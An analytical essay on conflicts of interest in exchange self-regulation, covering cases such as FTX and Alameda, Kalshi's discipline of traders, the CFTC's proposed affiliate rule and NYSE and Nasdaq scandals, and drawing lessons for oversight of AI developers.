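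The closest substitute is a study of listed companies' accounts. *The Effect of Stock Exchange Demutualization on Liquidity and Transparency* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) matches exchanges that had really changed hands, by going public and acquiring many shareholders besides brokers, with exchanges in similar markets that had not. It then pairs companies on the two sets of exchanges by industry, year and market value, and compares how their financial reports changed.

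After conversion, companies on the for-profit exchanges showed more statistical signs of massaged accounts than their counterparts did. For example, their profits were suspiciously smooth from year to year, and more of them reported profits just above zero. The change occurred among companies already listed, so the exchanges had not merely let in worse ones. The exchanges also suspended trading in companies' shares less often than before. The worsening accounts make it less likely that suspensions fell because companies were behaving better.

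This is the best evidence that the profit motive weakens oversight, but it is rather indirect. Huang and colleagues measured the quality of companies' accounts, and an exchange is only one of several bodies that influence it. The results also changed when they left out certain exchanges. In a later version of the paper, *Regulation takes a back seat to business concerns*, they attributed the decline to weaker oversight but could not tell whether the exchange or the national regulator had become less strict.

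The later version also found the decline only in countries with weak regulation, which fits the models in which an exchange polices well because a capable agency would otherwise step in. If the finding holds up, it is not encouraging for AI, where state supervisors have barely started work. It also suggests that a study of US exchanges alone might find no effect of ownership, because the SEC's supervision could mask it.

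### Prediction markets in 2026

Prediction markets are a newer example of exchanges run for profit. They sell "event contracts", which typically pay $1 if something happens, such as a candidate winning an election, and nothing if it doesn't. In the United States, a licensed prediction market is a self-regulatory organization under the CFTC, with a duty to discipline traders who cheat. Swope and Davidson's *Prediction Market Surveillance* reports that no licensed exchange had punished a trader for manipulation involving an event contract until February 25, 2026, when Kalshi, a startup, announced two cases.

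Kalshi brought disciplinary cases against a political candidate who had traded on his own candidacy and a video editor who had traded on what would appear in a YouTube channel's forthcoming videos. In August, it punished George Santos, a former congressman, who had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026) says that Santos made public statements about his plans, some of them false or misleading, to move the price.

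| Trader | Improper gain | Amount to pay | Ban | Chance of being caught above which cheating loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | $246 | $2,246 | 5 years | 11% |
| Video editor | $5,398 | $20,398 | 2 years | 26% |
| George Santos | $17,840 | $71,356 | Permanent | 25% |

The last column is the gain divided by the payment. It leaves out the ban and any embarrassment, so the true thresholds are probably lower. Santos had to pay four times what he made, which would deter a purely self-interested trader who thought the chance of being caught was above one in four. We don't know whether Kalshi catches that large a share of cheats, and we can't work it out from its published cases.

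Prediction markets have strict rules against insider trading. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) found that some platforms forbid kinds of insider trading that the government may not be able to prosecute. *Insider Trading In Prediction Markets* (Samuel, Leonard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kalshi has begun to screen out politicians and athletes before they can trade on their own campaigns or leagues. According to the same paper, exchanges have a commercial reason to be strict, because insider trading harms their own customers, who will leave if they think they are betting against insiders.

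The CFTC has encouraged exchanges to take the lead, and its chairman, Michael Selig, called them the agency's "first line of defense". After Kalshi's first two cases, the CFTC issued an advisory asserting its own power to punish such conduct, but it took no action against the two traders, who had traded fairly little. In April, Kalshi announced cases against three more candidates, and the CFTC and the Justice Department brought their first charges for insider trading on a prediction market. They accused a soldier of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket, a rival of Kalshi, by betting on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, in which he had taken part.

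Exchanges and the government have also worked on the same cases. Kalshi said it was working with the CFTC on suspicious bets about the president's speeches (Law360, *Kalshi Says Gov't Employee Traded On Trump Speeches*). The bets appeared to have earned a White House teleprompter operator about $90,000, and the operator was eventually ordered to pay $172,000 (CBS News, *Ex-White House teleprompter operator ordered to pay $172,000 for insider bets*). Kalshi also reported former congressman George Santos to the Justice Department in June, a source told Reuters (*Prediction market startup Kalshi permanently bans ex-US lawmaker Santos from trading*, 2026). The CFTC fined Santos and banned him from trading for three years (Dawson, 2026, *CFTC issues fine and trading ban to former Congressman George Santos*), and Kalshi banned him permanently a few weeks later.

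These cases show that a for-profit exchange will discipline traders in public, but the three in the table cost Kalshi hardly any business. One of them was the suspension of a candidate who had made $246. Deciding which contracts to offer is a harder test, because an exchange that refuses to list a contract gives up the income from every trade in it. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reported that in September the CFTC warned platforms about bets on whether someone will say certain words or attend an event. The CFTC told them to deal with the risk of manipulation before listing such contracts. Santos and the teleprompter operator had both traded in these contracts, so Kalshi could have prevented their offenses by not offering them.

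The CFTC has also scrutinized the platforms themselves. PYMNTS's *CFTC Investigation of Polymarket Broadens Compliance Questions for Prediction Markets* (2026) covered a reported investigation of Polymarket in July. *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the agency warned Kalshi in November to expect charges. That dispute is about whether Kalshi properly notified the agency of new contracts, not how it polices traders. Kalshi calls the matter a procedural error.

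### Customers worth keeping

Both member-owned and for-profit exchanges have been lenient towards customers they wanted to keep. The NYSE was still owned by its members when it abandoned its rule against listing companies with dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes than others. Macey and colleagues note that it did so when General Motors and Dow Jones threatened to move to Nasdaq. The long cure periods of 2019 were probably due in part to the same pressure, although they also spared shareholders the losses that follow a delisting.

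The evidence is much weaker for the separate claim that running exchanges for profit makes them enforce their rules less in general. That evidence comes mainly from the accounts of companies in weakly regulated countries. The NYSE's record suggests that an exchange's dependence on particular customers may matter more than whether it has shareholders. An AI developer with a nonprofit owner would also depend on its largest customers.

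## What happens when an exchange's affiliates trade on it?

An exchange that punishes a large customer risks losing that customer's fees. It has much more to lose when the trader is an affiliate, such as a firm with the same owner. Suppose a trader makes $100,000 by cheating other customers and pays the exchange $1,000 in fees. Stopping the trader would cost the exchange $1,000 if the trader is an outsider, but if one parent company owns them both, it would cost the parent $100,000. A fine from the exchange would do little to deter an affiliate, because the parent would be paying itself.

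Reiffen and Robe expected shareholders to be strict because they could capture the income that dishonest brokers had kept. Shareholders who own the trader don't have this incentive, because the trader's income is already theirs.

### On the other side of the customer's trade

Some affiliates are brokers, which pass on customers' orders and earn a commission. Others trade for their own account, which is more troubling because they profit directly from the exchange's other users. If an affiliate buys a contract from a customer for 40 cents and it turns out to be worth 60, the exchange's owner has gained 20 cents at the customer's expense.

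The CFTC's proposed rule, *Conflicts and Affiliations* (2026), describes how an exchange could help an affiliate that trades on it. The exchange controls how quickly each trader's orders arrive, what data each trader sees, and who trades first when several offer the same price. It also has information that other traders would pay for, such as its customers' waiting orders. The exchange also decides whether to investigate a suspicious trade, and outsiders would find favoritism there especially hard to detect because a decision not to investigate leaves few traces.

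The CFTC concluded that written procedures and disclosure can manage the conflict of interest when an exchange's affiliate is a broker, but not when the affiliate trades for its own account. The conflict then comes from the exchange's finances, so it remains even if everyone follows the procedures.

### FTX and Alameda Research

Sam Bankman-Fried owned 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm he co-founded in 2017, and a majority of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he launched in 2019. Alameda was a market maker on FTX from the start, meaning it continuously offered both to buy and to sell. The CFTC's *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) describes privileges for Alameda that FTX executives wrote into the exchange's software on Bankman-Fried's orders.

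FTX automatically sold off the positions of customers who had taken on too much risk, and advertised this as a safety feature, but it exempted Alameda. Alameda could also trade without having the assets in its account and withdraw what it borrowed. Once, when Alameda reached its borrowing limit, executives raised the limit to tens of billions of dollars. Its orders also skipped some of the checks applied to other traders' orders, and they arrived several milliseconds sooner, a significant advantage in automated trading.

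Alameda also held customers' money, because FTX had no bank accounts of its own for customer deposits when it opened. Customers wired dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent the money on its own business. Crypto prices fell sharply in the spring of 2022, and when lenders demanded repayment, Alameda took billions more from FTX. By the middle of that year it owed the exchange about $8 billion, more than FTX had ever earned, and in November FTX collapsed.

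Customers and investors had little chance of finding this out. According to the SEC, Bankman-Fried told investors that Alameda was an ordinary customer with "no special privileges". Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, said publicly in August 2022 that a barrier kept FTX's customer information away from her firm. One FTX company had a written policy on keeping customers' assets separate. But the CFTC alleged that the two companies shared offices and key staff, and that their managers had wide access to each other's systems.

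A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Ellison and Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, pleaded guilty. FTX and Alameda settled with the CFTC in 2024 for $12.7 billion, most of it restitution, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief*.

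FTX is an extreme case, and much of the damage came from taking customers' deposits, which an exchange's affiliate can do only if it has access to them. The main exchange was also outside US supervision. Bankman-Fried's group owned a smaller derivatives exchange that was registered with the CFTC, which believed that this exchange had kept its customers' assets separate. That suggests supervision helped, but it is a single comparison, and the group had bought the smaller exchange only about a year before the collapse.

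### Binance's house accounts

US agencies also accused Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, of letting its founder's firms trade on it. In a March 2023 complaint, the CFTC alleged that Binance traded on its own platform through about 300 accounts that its founder, Changpeng Zhao, owned directly or indirectly. Binance allegedly did not tell customers about this trading or monitor the accounts for fraud and manipulation.

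In its complaint that June, the SEC alleged that Sigma Chain, a trading firm Zhao owned, had traded with itself on Binance's US platform, making the market look busier than it was. An exchange's surveillance staff are supposed to catch this practice, called wash trading, but Binance stood to gain from it because a busy market attracts customers.

Most of the penalties against Binance and Zhao were for conduct other than the affiliated trading. Binance pleaded guilty in November 2023 to breaking US anti-money-laundering, licensing and sanctions laws and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering program and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. In the CFTC's case over illegally serving US customers and having poor controls, Binance agreed to pay $2.7 billion and Zhao $150 million. The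 SEC dropped its case in May 2025 as a matter of policy. No court decided whether the affiliated trading had cheated anyone, so the claims about Zhao's firms remain allegations.

### Who will quote a price on next week's weather?

Affiliated traders are now common in prediction markets. Kalshi, for example, has an affiliated market maker called Kalshi Trading. The CFTC says that "approximately eight" of the 27 derivatives exchanges it supervises have affiliated market makers, and elsewhere that "at least six" let affiliates trade for their own account.

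The case for these affiliates is that a new market needs someone to quote prices. Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether it will snow in Denver next Tuesday. A customer who wants to bet finds no one offering to take the other side, and leaves. Independent market makers stay away too, because they would have to commit money and staff to a market with no trading to repay them. An affiliate may be willing to quote anyway, since its parent profits if the exchange grows.

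On an ordinary exchange, this problem might go away once trading picked up. But prediction markets keep listing small contracts that expire within days or weeks, and professional market makers prefer the few large contracts. The CFTC therefore proposes to allow affiliated market makers permanently, not just while an exchange is getting started.

Opponents argue that an exchange can pay independent firms to quote prices instead, as the large exchange operator Cboe did when the CFTC asked for comments on affiliates in 2023. Independent firms may also stay away because they suspect that the affiliate gets better treatment. Their absence would make the exchange more dependent on the affiliate and less willing to discipline it. The CFTC replies that paying outsiders is not a perfect substitute for an affiliate across so many thinly traded contracts. This is plausible, but the agency gives no figures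 for how many contracts would lack quotes without affiliates. It asks the exchanges to report their affiliates' share of trading.

Other replies to the 2023 request went further. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued that the conflicts "cannot be successfully mitigated" and that the CFTC should ban exchanges from operating with affiliates, including brokers. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warned that combining these roles could distort competition and compromise oversight.

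CME Group, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, called an affiliate trading for its own account the "most acute" of the risks and asked for strict limits. Such limits would also serve CME's interests, because its main markets already attract plenty of independent traders and new competitors would be hurt much more. That does not make the argument wrong, and the CFTC largely accepted it.

### Last in the queue

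Under the proposed rule, an affiliate could not trade for its own account on its exchange unless it met the conditions for a market maker. It would have to continuously offer to buy and sell each product assigned to it. The exchange would set the minimum hours and the maximum gap between the affiliate's buying and selling prices in a filing to the CFTC. The affiliate could not take a "directional" position, meaning a bet that the price will move one way, except as a side effect of quoting both prices.

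The most distinctive condition concerns the order in which the exchange fills offers. Most exchanges fill the best price first and, among equal prices, the earliest offer. The proposed rule would put the affiliate last among equal prices, no matter when it made its offer. Suppose the affiliate and two other traders each offer to sell a contract at 60 cents, and a customer then orders 400 contracts at that price. The exchange would fill the other two traders' offers before the affiliate's.

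| Seller at 60 cents | Time of offer | Contracts offered | Sold under the usual rule | Sold under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate | 10:00 | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| Trader A | 10:01 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Trader B | 10:02 | 300 | 0 | 200 |

If the customer had ordered 700 contracts, Traders A and B would have sold all 500 of theirs and the affiliate would have sold the remaining 200. The affiliate can still trade first by offering a better price, say 59 cents, which saves the customer a cent on each contract. The condition therefore removes much of the benefit of getting orders in faster, which was one of Alameda's privileges. The CFTC also expects the condition to shrink the affiliate's role automatically as independent market makers arrive.

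The condition that an affiliate go last has no effect when nobody else is quoting a price. The CFTC acknowledges this, and elsewhere says it worries most about enforcement when the affiliate is the main or only market maker, because the exchange then depends on the affiliate to stay in business. Going last also doesn't stop an affiliate from using inside information. If it knew from the exchange's records that a contract was overpriced at 60 cents, it could offer to sell at 59 and still profit.

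The ban on directional bets may be hard to enforce. Suppose most customers think a contract is worth 58 cents, while the affiliate privately expects it to rise to 65. The affiliate can offer to buy at 59 and sell at 63. Customers will mostly sell to it, so it can build up the bet it wanted while quoting both prices all day. The CFTC considered limiting the size of the affiliate's position at the end of a trading period, but left this out of the proposal because honest market makers sometimes end up with large positions too. O'Boyle (2026), reporting on the proposal the day it appeared, also found it unclear how the CFTC would enforce parts of it.

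### Equal terms and outside checks

If the exchange offers its affiliate discounts or payments for trading, it would have to let independent members join the program on terms at least as good. Equal terms would still leave the affiliate with some advantage. Suppose a market maker earns 2 cents on each contract and pays the exchange a fee of 1 cent. An independent firm keeps 1 cent. The affiliate does too, but its parent also collects the fee, so the group earns 2 cents. The affiliate can therefore quote prices at which an independent firm would lose money. Customers benefit while the better prices last, but the exchange may never attract the independent firms that are supposed to replace its affiliate.

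The CFTC considered forbidding an exchange from funding its affiliate's trading, which might have reduced this advantage. It decided that exchanges would struggle to comply, because the same parent often funds both the exchange and the affiliate.

The exchange would also have to appoint an independent organization to monitor the affiliate's finances and positions and check that the exchange follows its own procedures on conflicts. Each year, the organization would certify to the CFTC and the exchange's board that the affiliate met the conditions, and provide evidence. An affiliate without a certificate would have to stop trading. The exchange would still choose the organization, and the CFTC has asked for comments on what "independent" should mean.

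This outside check has a significant gap, because under the rule the exchange would still investigate and discipline its own affiliate for, say, manipulating a price. The CFTC doubts that an exchange can credibly investigate an affiliate whose profits it depends on.

Before their first order of each session, customers would have to acknowledge a notice explaining the exchange's relationship with the affiliate in plain language, including that the affiliate's orders are filled last when prices are equal. A trader who sees the same notice every day will probably click through it without reading. The CFTC considered showing it only once, when a customer joins, but thought people should have the information when they trade.

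### Who examines the exchange's own broker?

Futures brokers hold their customers' money, so someone has to check that they are solvent and that they keep that money separate from their own. The exchanges share this work with the National Futures Association (NFA), a self-regulatory organization that every futures broker has to join and that doesn't run a market. CME examines the brokers that clear trades through it, and the NFA examines the rest.

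In October 2024 the NFA approved a new broker that CME owns jointly with another firm. CME asked the NFA to examine this broker but continued to examine the broker's competitors itself. The proposed rule would require every exchange with an affiliated broker to leave that broker's periodic examinations to an independent SRO. This should be easy to adopt, since exchanges already do it voluntarily and the rule would mainly prevent them from stopping. All six organizations and individuals who commented on the question in 2023, including CME, agreed with the principle.

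It would not entirely remove the exchange from supervising its affiliate. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains that an exchange must also monitor its brokers' finances during the trading day. The exchange could still do this for its own broker if it had procedures for dealing with the conflict.

Examining competitors is a harder problem, because an examiner sees confidential details of a broker's finances and customers. ICE, which runs rival exchanges, asked in 2023 whether any organization should audit "entities with which it competes". The CFTC proposes to let any broker that gives at least six months' notice choose the NFA as its examiner. According to Davis Polk, the broker would then have to stay with the NFA for at least three examination cycles.

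Brokers' choices would be public, so if brokers kept leaving CME, that might indicate that they did not trust it to be fair or that they expected the NFA to be more lenient. The CFTC recognizes this danger of a "race to the bottom" and would hold every examiner to the same standards, although some examiners can put less effort into applying them than others.

### An unfinished rule

The comment period ended on October 5, 2026, but the rule is still a proposal and could change considerably. The CFTC asked 77 questions, including whether to ban affiliates entirely from trading for themselves or to rely on general procedures. Selig, its chairman, cast the only vote on the proposal. In Markets Media's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rulemaking Concerning Affiliations* (2026), he presented it as a way to protect markets "without stifling novel market structures".

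In 2024 the CFTC proposed related rules on exchanges' governance and conflicts of interest, but it withdrew them in *Requirements for Designated Contract Markets and Swap Execution Facilities* (2025). There is more pressure to act this time because affiliated trading has grown. In February 2026 the FIA (2026), the futures industry's trade association, ranked conflicts at companies that combine these roles among the most important issues facing the agency.

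The rule would also depend on exchanges filing accurate descriptions of their market-maker programs. According to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update* (2026), CFTC staff warned exchanges in August that a growing number of their filings on incentive programs were deficient, particularly for prediction markets.

### What is the AI developer's trading arm?

An AI developer's own applications are the closest counterpart to an exchange's trading arm, and they often compete with products that other companies build on its models. For example, a startup's coding assistant might run on a developer's model. The developer sets the price the startup pays and its usage limits, decides when it gets the next model, and can see how much it uses the current one. If the developer sells a coding assistant too, it has reason to use these powers against the startup. The developer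 also judges whether both products follow its usage rules.

Some of the CFTC's conditions could be adapted here. A developer could give outside companies a new model on the same day as its own application team, and serve them first when computing capacity runs short. It could also charge its own application the published price. This would have the same weakness as equal trading fees, because the developer would be paying itself.

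The comparison between exchanges and AI developers has limits. US exchanges must give their members impartial access, but AI developers have no such general duty. An affiliate's gain on a trade is another trader's loss, while a developer's application may win customers by being better. A developer that favors its own application therefore creates mainly a competition problem. It becomes a safety problem if the developer tolerates behavior from its own product that would get a customer suspended.

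Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, for instance to write software and do research. The developer then benefits from the model's work while being responsible for monitoring it. Its staff may work without some of the safeguards that customers face, much as Alameda was exempt from FTX's limits. They can have good reasons for this, since testing what a model can do may require turning safeguards off. Alameda's victims were mostly FTX's own customers, but an accident with an internal model may mainly hurt third parties, as California alleges happened to Hugging Face. The developer then has less commercial reason to be careful.

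SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Developers write these summaries themselves. The CFTC's proposal is stricter in this respect, because an outside organization would have to certify that the exchange and its affiliate were following the rules.

A developer can also have a financial stake in the organization that evaluates its models, or the evaluator's staff can own shares in the developer. This is more like an exchange examining its own broker than like affiliate trading. The CFTC's rule covers only affiliates in which one firm can direct the other's management, so a developer could probably own 10% of an evaluator, or provide most of its income, without the evaluator counting as an affiliate. The CFTC can also send an exchange's broker for examination by the NFA,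 which every futures broker already has to join. AI developers have no equivalent body, so a developer barred from using an evaluator it controlled could choose another.

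## What did reforms of exchange self-regulation change?

Most stock exchanges, unlike the NFA, began by combining policing with a business, and reformers have since separated the two to varying degrees. The mildest reform puts the regulatory staff in a separate subsidiary of the same company. Some exchanges go further and pay an outside body to do the work, and some governments have given it to a public agency. The official records of the scandals that led to these reforms describe in detail how a conflicted regulator behaves, but there is much less evidence on whether the reforms worked.

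### Nasdaq's missing prices

In the early 1990s, US share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. The NASD owned the Nasdaq market and policed its dealers. The average Nasdaq stock had eleven dealers, so competition should have kept the gap between their buying and selling prices narrow.

*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, such as $20 1/8 or $20 3/8. Without odd eighths, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell cannot be narrower than 25 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250. With odd eighths, the loss could be as little as $125.

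On May 26 and 27, 1994, national newspapers reported on the study, which had raised the possibility that dealers were tacitly colluding. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd-eighth quotes on May 27. The average gap between bid and ask prices in those stocks fell by nearly half.

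Dealers had little to gain from offering better prices. A dealer that received a customer's order usually filled it at the best displayed price, even if a competitor had quoted that price. Quoting a better price therefore reduced all dealers' profits without attracting many more orders. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argues that these order-handling habits, together with the characteristics of each stock, explain the missing odd-eighth quotes without any collusion.

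That may have made the convention easy to sustain, but it does not readily explain the sudden change in May 1994. A 1996 report by the SEC, whose staff had reviewed thousands of hours of traders' phone recordings, also found that dealers sometimes harassed or refused to trade with competitors who broke the convention. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers.

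The NASD had known about the convention for years. At a meeting of its trading committee in June 1990, one member called it an "ethic", and the committee left the matter to a dealers' trade association. In 1992 a senior executive sent management a memo that noted the absence of odd-eighth quotes and the pressure on dealers who narrowed the spread, and recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. The NASD did not investigate on either occasion. When Christie and Schultz published their study, the NASD denied the problem and undertook research to discredit them.

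Dealers dominated the committee that shaped Nasdaq's trading rules, and the NASD was lax in enforcing rules that inconvenienced them. In 1994 at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades reached the public record late, compared with 0.09% at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The NASD was stricter with brokers that used an automatic system for small orders. Dealers disliked this system because it made them trade at their quoted prices. When these brokers applied for membership, the NASD imposed conditions that were not in its rules.

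### A separate subsidiary

In November 1994, six months after the newspaper reports, the NASD appointed a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman to review its structure. The committee recommended separating the market from its regulator, and in 1996 the NASD created one subsidiary to run Nasdaq and another, NASD Regulation, to do the policing. Each subsidiary's board had equal numbers of industry and outside members, and outsiders held a majority on the parent's board.

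The SEC censured the NASD that August. It also required professional hearing officers to preside over disciplinary cases, although industry members would still form the majority of each panel. The NASD had to build a record that followed every order from receipt to execution, and it agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance, enforcement and internal audit. The SEC (1996) said in its annual report that it accepted this spending in place of a fine.

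Investors got better prices after the Nasdaq reforms. *Competition on the Nasdaq and the impact of recent market reforms* (Weston, 2000) found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, and that lower dealer costs could not explain the change. Weston concluded that dealers' excess profits had shrunk. But the reforms in the study were mainly new SEC trading rules, which took effect in 1997 and made dealers display customers' orders when these offered a better price than their own. The study therefore provides little evidence about the effect of NASD Regulation.

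Late reporting of trades also declined, but the decline began in 1995, before NASD Regulation existed. The NASD had started to enforce the reporting rules more firmly in late 1994, when the SEC was already investigating it. Neither improvement can be confidently credited to the new subsidiary.

The NASD still owned both NASD Regulation and Nasdaq, though it later sold Nasdaq. Robert Glauber, the NASD's chairman, testified at a 2006 hearing that the best way to keep the public's trust was to have an independent organization regulate brokerage firms (Senate Banking Committee, *A Review of Self-Regulatory Organizations in the Securities Markets*, 2007).

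### Four thousand alerts

At the NYSE, a single "specialist" firm handled the trading in each stock. It matched customers' orders and was allowed to trade for itself only when necessary to keep the market orderly. Suppose one customer wants to sell 1,000 shares and another wants to buy 1,000. The specialist should pair them at, say, $20.02. If it instead buys the shares at $20.00 and sells them at $20.04, it takes $40 from the two customers.

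Between 1999 and 2003, all seven specialist firms made such trades or traded ahead of customers in similar ways. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (2005) puts the harm to customers at more than $158 million. In 2004 the firms agreed to give up that amount and pay about $90 million in penalties.

The exchange had software to detect this trading, but had set it to miss most violations. It raised an alert only if the customer's order had been visible for 90 seconds (later 60) and the gap between buying and selling prices was at least 6.25 cents. The exchange kept the 6.25-cent threshold for nearly a year and a half after prices began to move in single cents. Analysts generally checked each firm's alerts for one random day a month. The exchange's internal auditors recommended a broader check in 1996. Managers agreed that year but did not introduce it until June 2002.

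Even so, the software produced plenty of evidence:

| NYSE's response, 1999–2002 | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts | Almost 4,000 |
| Alerts referred for investigation | About 200 |
| Letters of admonition | 6 |
| Fines | 24, totaling about $17,500 |
| Cases sent to the enforcement division | 0 |

Staff estimated that about 75% of the alerts they reviewed were likely violations. If the unreviewed alerts were similar, the software had found roughly 3,000 likely violations. The exchange's fines came to about $1 for every $9,000 of harm.

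Investigators accepted one firm's explanation that most of its violations were clerical errors, even though a specialist needed only two keystrokes to pair two customers' orders and several more to trade ahead of them. They also dropped a case because the customer had lost only $37. Senator Richard Shelby said at the 2006 hearing that one specialist had made 40,000 illegal trades in three stocks. At $37 each, those trades would have cost customers almost $1.5 million.

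In 1999 the SEC found that the New York Stock Exchange had failed for several years to stop illegal trading by independent brokers on its floor, and had learned of one scheme only when federal prosecutors told it. The SEC ordered the exchange to continuously monitor everyone who traded on the floor, including specialists. But when the exchange rewrote its surveillance manual in 2000, it put less emphasis on detecting specialists who stepped between customers to trade for themselves.

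### The chairman's pay and NYSE Regulation

Richard Grasso, the NYSE's chairman and chief executive, ran both its business and its policing. In August 2003 the exchange disclosed that it had paid him $139.5 million in retirement benefits and incentives. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Chief Rips Huge Grasso Pay Package* reported that SEC chairman William Donaldson asked whether such a payout would compromise the exchange's ability to regulate investment banks. The exchange's board included the heads of some Wall Street firms that Grasso's staff policed.

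Grasso resigned that September. An investigation the exchange commissioned estimated that $144.5 million to $156.7 million of his compensation was excessive, according to Accounting Today's *Grasso's Pay 'Far Beyond Reasonable,' Process Flawed*. It also found that he had effectively "hand-selected" friends for the committee that set his pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Grasso Pay Process*. New York's attorney general sued to recover most of the money, but the state's highest court dismissed the claims in 2008.

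In December 2003 the SEC approved a new structure for the NYSE. All directors except the chief executive now had to be independent of member firms and listed companies. The exchange also created the post of chief regulatory officer, who reported to a committee of independent directors. According to Accounting Today's *NYSE Names Thain CEO, Governance Changes Ok'd*, this committee controlled the regulatory budget and staffing. In *Statement Regarding the NYSE Approval Order*, SEC commissioner Campos (2003) called the reform only the "start of the beginning" and said the scandals had raised the question of whether the NYSE could ever police itself honestly.

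The SEC's 2005 settlement added an outside check. The SEC again imposed no fine, because the exchange promised to set aside $20 million for an independent auditor to examine its policing of floor traders every two years through 2011. The chief regulatory officer had to certify each year for five years that the exchange was complying with the order (SEC, 2005). The exchange also agreed to improve its trading software so that specialists could not trade ahead of customers.

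A month later the SEC reached a similar settlement with the much smaller National Stock Exchange, which had to set aside $1 million for an auditor. The SEC (2005) also made the exchange's chief executive, David Colker, pay a $100,000 penalty. No executive had to pay anything personally under the NASD and NYSE settlements.

When the NYSE gained outside shareholders in 2006, it moved its policing into NYSE Regulation, a nonprofit company within the group. John Thain, Grasso's successor as chief executive, described the arrangement at the Senate hearing. Most of NYSE Regulation's directors did not sit on the parent's board. The exchange funded the company under a contract. NYSE Regulation could not pass spare cash to the rest of the group, and it could spend fines only on regulation. The group therefore could not profit directly from heavy fines or unspent regulatory funds, although the exchange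 could still try to negotiate a smaller regulatory budget.

Several large customers and investors wanted exchanges to be completely separate from their regulators. The broker Charles Schwab urged for-profit exchanges to give up ownership of their regulators. Thain replied that regulators who work close to a market understand it better. For example, he said, NYSE Regulation had helped design the exchange's new electronic trading system, so that protections were part of the software from the start.

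Outsiders have little evidence for judging the results. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says in *Regulatory Auditor for the NYSE*, a description of its own work, that it audited the exchange from 2005 to 2013 and reported to the SEC and the exchange. Its findings do not seem to be public. The SEC's cases against the NYSE in 2012, 2014 and 2018 concerned other failings, which is mildly encouraging. But computers replaced most floor trading in the same years, which would have removed much of the specialists' opportunity to cheat regardless of who regulated them.

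The exchange was also slow to punish individuals. The SEC later found that a group of specialists had broken NYSE rules but had not committed fraud. It directed its lawyers to seek an order requiring the exchange to discipline those it had not punished.

### Policing under contract

In 2006, almost 200 brokerage firms belonged to both the NYSE and the NASD, so they faced two rulebooks and two sets of inspections. The following year, the two organizations combined their supervision of firms in FINRA, mainly to remove this duplication. The change also gave the work to a body that no exchange owned.

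The NYSE continued to watch trading on its own market until June 2010, when it hired FINRA under a regulatory services agreement. Under such an agreement, an exchange pays another self-regulatory organization to do its surveillance or enforcement. Kern and Bosch, two lawyers who described the arrangement in 2016, note that the SEC wanted surveillance across markets because trading had spread among them. A manipulator might buy shares on one exchange to push up the price and sell a larger holding on another. Each exchange would see only half the scheme, but FINRA could combine their records. In 2011 the NYSE also handed its insider trading investigations to FINRA.

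An exchange that outsources its policing under a regulatory services agreement remains legally responsible for it. When the contract ends, the exchange can hire a different provider or take the work back. FINRA therefore had some reason to keep the NYSE satisfied, much as an auditor does with a client.

The NYSE later took back part of the work. In October 2014, less than a year after Intercontinental Exchange bought it, the exchange announced it would not renew the contract. Since January 2016, NYSE Regulation has again handled surveillance, investigation and enforcement under rules specific to its own markets. The exchange said it wanted direct responsibility for monitoring these markets and that its expertise and closeness to them would help it detect violations early.

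FINRA kept the work that depends on seeing several markets, along with insider trading cases and the inspection of firms. Its hearing officers also chair the NYSE's disciplinary hearings, because the exchange expected too few cases to justify employing its own. But a committee of the exchange's regulatory staff must approve each settlement or complaint, including some in cases that FINRA investigated.

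The exchange's reasons are sensible, particularly since it would have answered to the SEC for FINRA's mistakes. But the decision brought policing back into a for-profit group, and the exchange could do this simply by letting a contract expire. No public evaluation appears to compare enforcement before and after either the 2010 or the 2016 change.

### Giving the job to the state

The London Stock Exchange used to decide which companies met the UK's official listing standards. In May 2000, as the exchange was becoming a shareholder-owned company, the government transferred this job to the Financial Services Authority, then the national financial regulator. The transfer, which no scandal had forced, removed the worry that a profit-seeking exchange would lower the official standards to attract companies. The exchange continued to monitor trading and to write the rules for AIM, its market for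 smaller companies.

A public agency can come under commercial pressure too. In 2023 Parliament told the authority's successor to take account of the UK's international competitiveness. The next year, after complaints that London was losing companies to New York, the agency relaxed the listing rules, including those on dual-class shares. The NYSE had once done much the same under similar pressure.

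In 2006 ASX, which runs Australia's main stock exchange, moved its supervisory staff into a separate subsidiary. In August 2010 the government transferred supervision of trading and brokers to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). ASX had faced criticism after a broker, Opes Prime, collapsed in 2008, but the government made the transfer mainly to let other exchanges compete with it. ASX could hardly have supervised trading on its competitors' markets without being suspected of bias. ASX still enforces its listing rules against other companies, while ASIC oversees ASX's own compliance with them.

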